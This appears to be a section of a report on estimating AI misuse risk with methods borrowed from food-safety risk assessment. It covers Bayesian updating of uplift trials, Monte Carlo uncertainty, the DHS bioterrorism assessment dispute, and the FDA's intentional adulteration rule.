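Suppose that an expert expects AI to double the chance of success, with a 90% range for the risk ratio from 0.5 to 8. This is close to what the superforecasters predicted. The trial gave a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Ratios are easier to combine as logarithms, because both distributions are then roughly bell-shaped:

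- The prior has a centre of ln 2 = 0.69 and a standard deviation of ln 4/1.645 = 0.84.
- The trial has a centre of ln 0.79 = −0.24 and a standard deviation of (ln 2.62 − ln 0.24)/3.92 = 0.61.

Each one counts in proportion to one over its standard deviation squared, which is about 1.41 for the prior and 2.69 for the trial. The updated centre is their weighted average:

(1.41 × 0.69 − 2.69 × 0.24)/(1.41 + 2.69) ≈ 0.08

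Converting back from logarithms gives a risk ratio of about 1.1. The updated standard deviation is 1/√(1.41 + 2.69), or 0.49, which gives a 90% range from 0.5 to 2.4.

Another expert might start with a median of 5 and the same spread on the logarithmic scale. The same trial would lower that expert's median to about 1.5, with a range from 0.7 to 3.4. The first expert would now put the chance that AI at least doubles the success rate at 11%, and the second would put it at 28%. Both would have moved much closer to the trial's result, but they could still reasonably disagree about whether a model needs safeguards.

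The next table shows how their estimates would change if trials of different sizes had all found the same ratio of 0.79.

| Size of trial | Prior median of 2 | Prior median of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| A quarter of the actual size | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Actual size | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Ten times the actual size | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The choice of expert would hardly affect the estimate with ten times as many participants, but would nearly double it with a quarter as many, which is still more than most company trials have. An estimator with little data should therefore publish the prior, say where it came from and show the result under at least one other prior. The estimator should also choose the prior before seeing the data, since anyone who wanted a particular answer could otherwise choose the prior that produces it.

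If a panel already knows the trial's result, its estimates reflect that result, so updating them with the trial counts the same evidence twice. The updated ratio applies only to AI models from mid-2025. For a newer model, an estimator could use that ratio as the prior, but with a wider range and probably a higher median.

### Carrying uncertainty through a chain

A risk model may contain dozens of such ranges. Modellers can combine them using Monte Carlo simulation, as Righetti did, by repeatedly drawing random values from each range. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final estimate is. Lake and colleagues used 500 runs to carry the uncertainty in their inputs through to their estimates of illnesses and deaths, which gave a range of 680 million to 1.09 billion foodborne illnesses. Using more runs makes the results smoother, but it doesn't add any information about the world.

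The simulation has to keep variability separate from uncertainty. Variability means real differences between people or cases, and uncertainty is lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack and their chance of success averages 1%. If one person in a hundred has the skill to succeed and the others do not, about ten will succeed. Now suppose all 1,000 are equally skilled, and experts see a 1% chance that the method works for everyone and a 99% chance that it works for nobody. The expected number of successes is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. A government would prepare very differently for these two cases.

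Modellers can separate uncertainty from variation between individuals by running one simulation inside another. The outer simulation draws a value for everything that is uncertain, such as which dose-response curve is correct. For each draw, the inner simulation models many individuals who differ in, for example, their immunity or the strain they swallow. Each outer run gives one possible risk for the whole population, and the spread between outer runs shows how uncertain the experts are about that risk.

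The simulation also has to allow for links between the steps. Suppose two experts assess a five-step attack, and one thinks each step has a 10% chance of success while the other thinks 50%. If the simulation draws each step's value from either expert at random, the average chance of completing the attack is 0.3^5, or 0.24%. If it keeps each expert's answers together, the average is (0.1^5 + 0.5^5)/2, or 1.6%, more than six times as high. The team's cyber models, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, avoid this mistake by running the simulation separately for each expert and then pooling the results.

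The arithmetic is the same if half of all attackers succeed at 10% of steps and the other half at 50%. People who are good at one step are often good at the next, so multiplying separate success rates in the Active Site trial greatly underestimated how many people completed the whole sequence. Anterola and colleagues multiply conditional probabilities, which is correct for a single chain, but they give attackers of different skill the same probabilities and acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages.

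Treating the steps as independent also makes the final range too narrow. Suppose the probability of each of five steps is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 12. If the experts are too high or too low on every step at once, it is uncertain by a factor of 243. The actual uncertainty is usually somewhere between the two. Steps can also be linked in the opposite direction, as when an attacker who spends heavily on one step has less money for the next. A modeller who doesn't know how strong the links are can run the simulation once with independent errors and once with fully linked errors, and report both ranges.

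## Where does the comparison with food poisoning break down?

The comparison breaks down mainly because attackers, unlike microbes, make choices. They can look for the least protected target, wait for a better day and learn from a failed attempt. Modellers can deal with most of these differences by adding a model of the attacker's choices to the risk equation. New kinds of attack are harder to handle, because modellers cannot add up the harm from attacks they have not thought of.

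### Attackers can switch targets

Attackers might respond to better security at one company by switching to another, whereas bacteria do not move next door when a restaurant starts using separate boards for chicken and lettuce. Suppose 100 attackers split evenly between two AI companies and succeed 10% of the time at each, so ten succeed on average. One company then improves its security and cuts the success rate there to 1%. If the attackers keep choosing as before, between five and six will succeed on average. If they all switch to the other company, the average will still be ten.

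Attackers can also switch between AI models, so safeguards on one model prevent little harm if an equally capable model has none. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" and cite Google DeepMind's view that its framework will protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations offer similar protection. But their formula for the exposure scalar, the multiplier for each way of releasing a model, has no term for users who move to a rival model.

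AI may also help attackers reach larger, more valuable and better defended victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls this "target uplift" and examines it for ransomware and for attacks that disrupt infrastructure. Where target uplift occurs, AI raises the harm per successful attack as well as the chance of success, so a modeller who uses the average harm from past attacks will underestimate the total harm.

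### The dispute over bioterrorism risk assessment

American risk analysts spent several years arguing about how to model attackers' choices. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. It used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each decision or event between the start of an attack and its consequences. Experts estimated the probability of each branch, including the attackers' choices of agent and target. Engineers had developed the method to analyze accidents at nuclear power plants. In a 2006 briefing that DHS later released, the contractor, Battelle, called the move from reactor accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward".

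The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) disagreed. Its committee found mathematical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and a basic problem with how terrorists were modeled. In a draft that DHS quotes, the committee wrote that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". That means analysts should use the attacker's goals and options to work out what the attacker would choose, instead of asking experts how likely each choice is.

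In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, published soon afterwards, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) imagine the department's method applied to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to that choice of target and weapon, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant.

This example is weaker than it seems, because any single scenario out of thousands should have a small probability. If an event tree contains 10,000 scenarios, each with a yearly probability of one in 100,000, there is still about a 10% chance that one of them will happen this year. The committee's better objection was that the experts' probabilities did not depend on the consequences. Suppose attackers have ten options, of which nine would kill 100 people and one would kill 10,000. Experts who consider all ten equally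 likely would estimate that a successful attack kills 1,090 people on average, but attackers who know the consequences and want to kill as many people as possible would choose the option that kills 10,000.

DHS responded by commissioning a technical note from Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt and polling seven prominent risk analysts. Five agreed that event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying on event trees alone and wanted to add other methods. But the analysts answered only about event trees in general and were not necessarily familiar with DHS's assessment, so the poll is not evidence that DHS had used them well.

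Ezell and von Winterfeldt accept that terrorists adapt, and propose that experts estimate probabilities for the current defences, motives and capabilities, then estimate them again whenever a new defence is introduced. Ezell and four co-authors made a similar argument in *Risk Analysis* in 2010. The approach works for estimating current risk, because an expert who knows how attackers behave today has already allowed for their response to today's defences. It works less well for choosing between defences. Ten possible defences can be combined in 1,024 ways, and no panel will produce new probabilities for each combination, so analysts need a rule for predicting how attackers will respond.

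Parnell and colleagues describe three ways to build such a rule:

- A decision model treats the choices of terrorists and of the government as decisions, and everything else, such as whether an agent works, as a matter of chance.
- A three-level model lets the defender invest first, then lets the attacker see those defences and pick the best response, and finally lets the defender react with whatever the investments provided.
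- A game-theoretic model looks for the best strategy on each side while the consequences vary at random.

All three require an assumption about what attackers want. An attacker who cares about publicity, revenge or money may not choose the option that kills the most people, and a novice may choose a familiar method over a better one. A modeller can allow for this by assigning a probability to each type of attacker, but those probabilities have to come from expert judgement.

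The Department of Homeland Security promised in a statement on its website to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments. But according to Parnell and colleagues, none of the changes in the department's 2008 update would have altered the committee's verdict.

### Attackers who read the estimates or do their own research

A later paper took the criticism further. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to the formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the harm if it does. This is almost the same as the risk equation for AI misuse, so their objections apply to both. (Gerald Brown had also served on the National Research Council's committee, so the two critiques are not independent.)

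Their simplest examples concern attackers who learn the results of the analysis. If attackers avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, the ranking becomes wrong. If they are unsure what would work and attempt whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will turn out to be correct. Published estimates of AI uplift might have either effect. A report that one model helps attackers more than its rivals could lead them to choose that model, or deter them if they expect its developer to be monitoring use more closely.

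Attackers also decide when to act, so keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem. Suppose an attacker's chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. An attacker who picks a day at random succeeds half the time, while one who waits for a day when the chance is at least 80% succeeds 90% of the time and waits five days on average. The probability of success depends on the attacker's patience, which the formula leaves out. Participants in an uplift trial all start on the same day, whether or not they feel ready, so their success rate may be lower than that of attackers who choose when to act.

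Attackers can also do research before they choose. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts the deaths if that attack succeeds to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. The attacker seems likely to choose B, so the traditional advice is to protect heavily against B.

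If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 60% chance that it would and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker uses A, which has a 30% chance of success. The table shows the expected number of deaths. Some figures come from the paper and the rest follow from its assumptions. In the last column, the attacker can research both attacks and uses A if both would work.

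| Defence | No research | Research on B | Research on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Heavy protection against B is best only if the attacker can't do research. Brown and Cox recommend a robust decision, which is the option with the least bad worst case. Here that is light protection against both, because expected deaths never exceed 144,000. But if the attacker can't do research, this option leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than heavy protection against B.

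Probabilities can still be useful in this example. A defender who is unsure whether the attacker can research B, and who wants to minimise expected deaths, would also choose light protection if the chance of research were above 62.5%. The traditional analysis went wrong by leaving out what the attacker might learn, and a modeller can add that.

Brown and Cox also conclude that the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks, because the attacker will then sometimes give up. Their own figures contradict this. The chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. Similarly, an AI model that helped people recognise and abandon plans that would fail could reduce the number of attempted attacks and still increase the harm.

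In the paper's last example, a defender has records of about 2,100 past attacks but doesn't know that some of the attackers were elite and others ordinary.

| Attackers | Success with attack A | Success with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

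B works nearly twice as often as A for elite attackers and twice as often for ordinary ones. But ordinary attackers made most of the attempts with B, which makes it look harder, so the defender would conclude that A is the greater danger. If the defender blocks A and everyone switches to B, the success rate will rise for both groups.

Records of AI misuse could mislead in the same way. If skilled attackers avoid a public model because its maker might report them, most people who misuse it will be novices, and their low success rate will make the model look less helpful than it is. A randomized trial avoids this error because the researchers decide who gets the model.

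Ezell replied that the paper had merely "repackaged" limitations he and his co-authors had already identified. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answer that he refuted none of their examples. If both are right, they still disagree about whether analysts can correct for these limitations by thinking harder about what terrorists know. Brown and Cox say the attempt may be "worse than useless" when attackers know things that the analysts do not. That is true of the last example, since analysts could not discover the two groups however long they thought about the totals. But a robust decision has a similar weakness, because a defender can prepare only for possibilities that someone has listed.

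### Repeated attempts can teach

Exposure to a microbe can leave a person partly immune, so the next exposure is less dangerous. An attacker who fails may learn something, which makes the next attempt more dangerous. If the chance of success on attempt k is p_k, given that the earlier attempts failed, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_10)

The table shows the result under four assumptions. In all of them, the average chance of success on the first attempt is 2%.

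| What happens over ten attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| The chance halves after each attempt, as with growing immunity | 4% |
| One person in ten has a 20% chance every time, and the others have none | 9% |
| Every attempt has an independent 2% chance | 18% |
| The chance rises by one percentage point after each failure | 49% |

A trial that gives each participant one attempt would have a success rate of about 2% in every case, so it could not show which row applies. Researchers would have to follow the same people through several attempts. The Active Site trial allowed repeated attempts, and the AI group needed fewer of them to succeed at the routine task. This may mean that AI helps people learn from failure, or only that the group's first attempts were better.

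A failed attempt can also get an attacker caught, which prevents further attempts. If the attacker in the last row had a one in five chance of being caught after each failure, the chance of eventual success would fall from 49% to 18%, the same as with no learning. Detection is therefore more useful against attackers who learn, because it stops them before their best attempts. It helps less when people can practise the difficult steps in private.

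Attackers can also learn from one another. If one person finds a way around an AI model's safeguards and publishes it, everyone's chance of success rises at once. Attempts by different people are then no longer independent, and a risk model that treats them as independent will underestimate how much the harm could vary from year to year.

These differences don't rule out the dose-response method. Modellers can make the chance of success depend on the number of earlier attempts, and they can simulate the spread of a new technique, but they lack data on how fast attackers learn.

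### Curves that change within months

The Salmonella curve that FAO and WHO fitted for their 2002 risk assessment was still in their manual in 2021. An uplift estimate goes out of date much faster, because new AI models appear every few months.

The curves that link benchmark scores to risk in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* are a partial solution. They are static, with attackers, defences and habits held as they were in 2025. They also end at the hardest task in the benchmark, so once an AI model reliably solves every task, a better model gets the same score and the same estimated risk. The estimated risk at that point was already well above the estimate for the best AI systems of the time.

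A model's safeguards also change over time. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success while the safeguards work and a 1% chance while they are broken, and they are broken for one month a year. The average chance over the year is 0.175%, but an attacker who waits for that month has a 1% chance, almost six times the average. Anyone who tests the safeguards on a single day will probably miss the bad month. A better estimate would include how often the safeguards fail and how quickly the company repairs them.

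Defenders can also use AI, which has no parallel in food poisoning. If AI triples attackers' chance of success against today's software, but also helps software companies remove two thirds of the flaws that attackers rely on, the two effects could cancel out. An uplift study with a fixed target would still measure a risk ratio of 3. The 32-step simulated network is a fixed target in this sense. Anterola and colleagues explain that tests on it use a fixed route of entry to keep results comparable.

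How much defenders benefit depends largely on timing. A company may need weeks to repair a flaw that an attacker can use on the day it is found, so giving defenders a new model first could reduce harm even if attackers get the same model later. Uplift estimates can also help defenders, and one purpose of the cyber risk models is to identify the steps of an attack where AI helps most. If defenders then strengthen their defenses against those steps, the original estimates will be too high for them and perhaps too low for whatever attackers try next.

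### One event instead of millions of meals

In the salad example, a city where people eat a million salads a year should expect about a thousand illnesses. If that estimate is right, the number would usually fall between about 940 and 1,060, so a few years of records would be enough to detect a bad estimate.

Righetti's baseline for biological attacks averages 3,750 deaths a year, but in more than 99.8% of years nobody would die, and in the others the toll could be in the millions. The average is still a reasonable way to compare two policies, but it is a poor guide to how much money a government should set aside for an emergency. Deadly years are also too rare for anyone to correct the average from experience in time.

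A company also has too little incentive to prevent a loss much larger than its own value. In its impact analysis of a rule on deliberate contamination, FDA points out that a food company can lose no more than it is worth, while an attack through its products could cost society far more. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of a $130 billion disaster by 0.3 percentage points would be worth $390 million a year to society but only $15 million a year to a company worth $5 billion. By contrast, the company has good reason to prevent ordinary food poisoning, because small incidents damage its sales. The same argument applies to an AI company whose model could contribute to harm larger than the company's value.

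### How the FDA regulates deliberate contamination

A 2011 law ordered the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to protect food from people who want to poison it. The agency's answer was FDA's *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016), a rule that requires food factories to carry out a vulnerability assessment. For each step in production, a factory must consider three things:

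- how many people a contaminant added at that step could harm, and how badly
- how easily someone could get physical access to the food
- whether an attacker could succeed in contaminating it.

The FDA's rule on intentional adulteration requires a food factory to assess each processing step on three factors: the harm to public health if a contaminant were added, the degree of physical access to the product, and an attacker's ability to contaminate it. If risk is the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success, the first factor corresponds to the harm per success and the other two to the probability of success. The rule leaves out the number of attempts, so a factory must protect every step with a significant vulnerability, however unlikely it thinks an attack is.

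A low frequency of past attacks is weak evidence about the future when attackers adapt. FDA considers an attack unlikely and knows of no imminent threat, but it notes that terrorist groups tend to turn to less protected targets when others become harder to attack. When oilseed processors asked for an exemption because nobody had ever attacked their industry, the agency refused, since the lack of past attacks did not rule out a future one.

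The agency also considered requiring protection only after a credible threat, but decided against it because a warning might never come, or might not name the food or the place, and many factories could not act quickly enough. The rule does let the agency make factories review their plans when a new threat appears, so information about attackers can supplement the basic protections but not replace them.

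Factories must assume that the attacker may be an employee. In 2013, a contract worker at a Japanese factory deliberately contaminated frozen food, causing at least 2,843 mild illnesses and a recall of 6.4 million packages. According to the FDA, the worker was probably trying to hurt the company rather than cause mass harm. A model that assumes attackers want to kill as many people as possible would not have predicted this case, but checking who could reach the food might have prevented it.

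Leaving out frequency makes it hard to show that the rule is worth its cost, which FDA estimates at $280 million to $490 million a year for food producers. Its economists could not estimate how many attacks the rule would prevent, so they calculated how many it would have to prevent to pay for itself. The last column of the table is the yearly cost divided by the number of attacks.

| Kind of attack | Number the rule must prevent to break even | Implied harm per attack |
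|---|---|---|
| Similar to past deliberate contamination in the United States | 28 to 48 a year | about $10 million |
| As harmful as a major historical outbreak | 1 or 2 a year | a few hundred million dollars |
| Catastrophic, with thousands of deaths | 1 every 270 to 460 years | about $130 billion |

The rule is clearly not worth its cost if it prevents only attacks like those of the past, but may be worth it if it prevents a catastrophe. Officials still have to judge whether it could plausibly prevent one every few centuries, but that is easier than estimating an exact frequency. The figures are for attacks prevented, not attempted, so if the protections stop only half of catastrophic attacks, someone would have to attempt one every 135 to 230 years for the rule to break even.

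Capability thresholds for AI are more like this rule than like a dose-response model. They concern what a model could help someone do, and companies can apply them without knowing how many people will try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* criticises this approach because a company that never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are sufficient. Food regulators have the same difficulty. FDA concedes that most measures against deliberate contamination, such as restricting access, are not suited to scientific validation in the way that measures against ordinary food poisoning are.

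The rule exempts companies with less than $10 million a year in sales, which leaves attackers some easier targets, though contaminated food from a small company would usually reach fewer people. Some companies objected that a written plan listing a factory's weak points would help an attacker. FDA replied that the plans are essential and encouraged factories to protect them. AI companies face the same problem when they decide how much to publish about their models' dangerous abilities.

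For deliberate contamination, the agency kept the general food safety procedure, in which a company identifies hazards, controls them and checks that the controls work, but it changed what the company looks for.

### New kinds of attack

A model of the attacker's choices can predict a switch from one attack to another only if the model includes the second attack.

The method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* depends on known attacks at every stage. The researchers chose nine representative scenarios because the full range of possible attacks is too large to model in detail. They divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated the baseline from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. A new kind of attack has no past cases, and its steps may not be in the catalogue.

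An attack may have a baseline success rate of zero. If nobody could carry it out without AI and one person in a thousand can with AI, the risk difference is 0.1 percentage points, but the risk ratio would require dividing by zero. Experts could still estimate the difference if someone has thought to ask them about the attack.

Attackers have a reason to look for methods that defenders have overlooked, so the attacks missing from a model may be the ones whose share of the harm grows fastest. Food safety assessors also miss hazards, since they cannot count illnesses from a microbe that nobody has identified, but that microbe does not become more common because assessors are watching the known ones. A total for the known attacks is best read as a minimum, and a fall in that total may partly reflect attackers switching to methods the model leaves out.

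This objection defeats the method as a way to estimate total risk, and a more detailed model of the known attacks would not help. Brown and Cox suggest spending less effort guessing where the risk is greatest and more on resilience, which means designing systems that keep working or recover quickly after many kinds of disruption. Backup copies of a hospital's records, for example, are useful whether it loses the originals to a familiar attack, a new one or a fire. Even with resilient systems, however, an AI company deciding whether a particular model is safe to release still needs an estimate of how much the model adds to known attacks.
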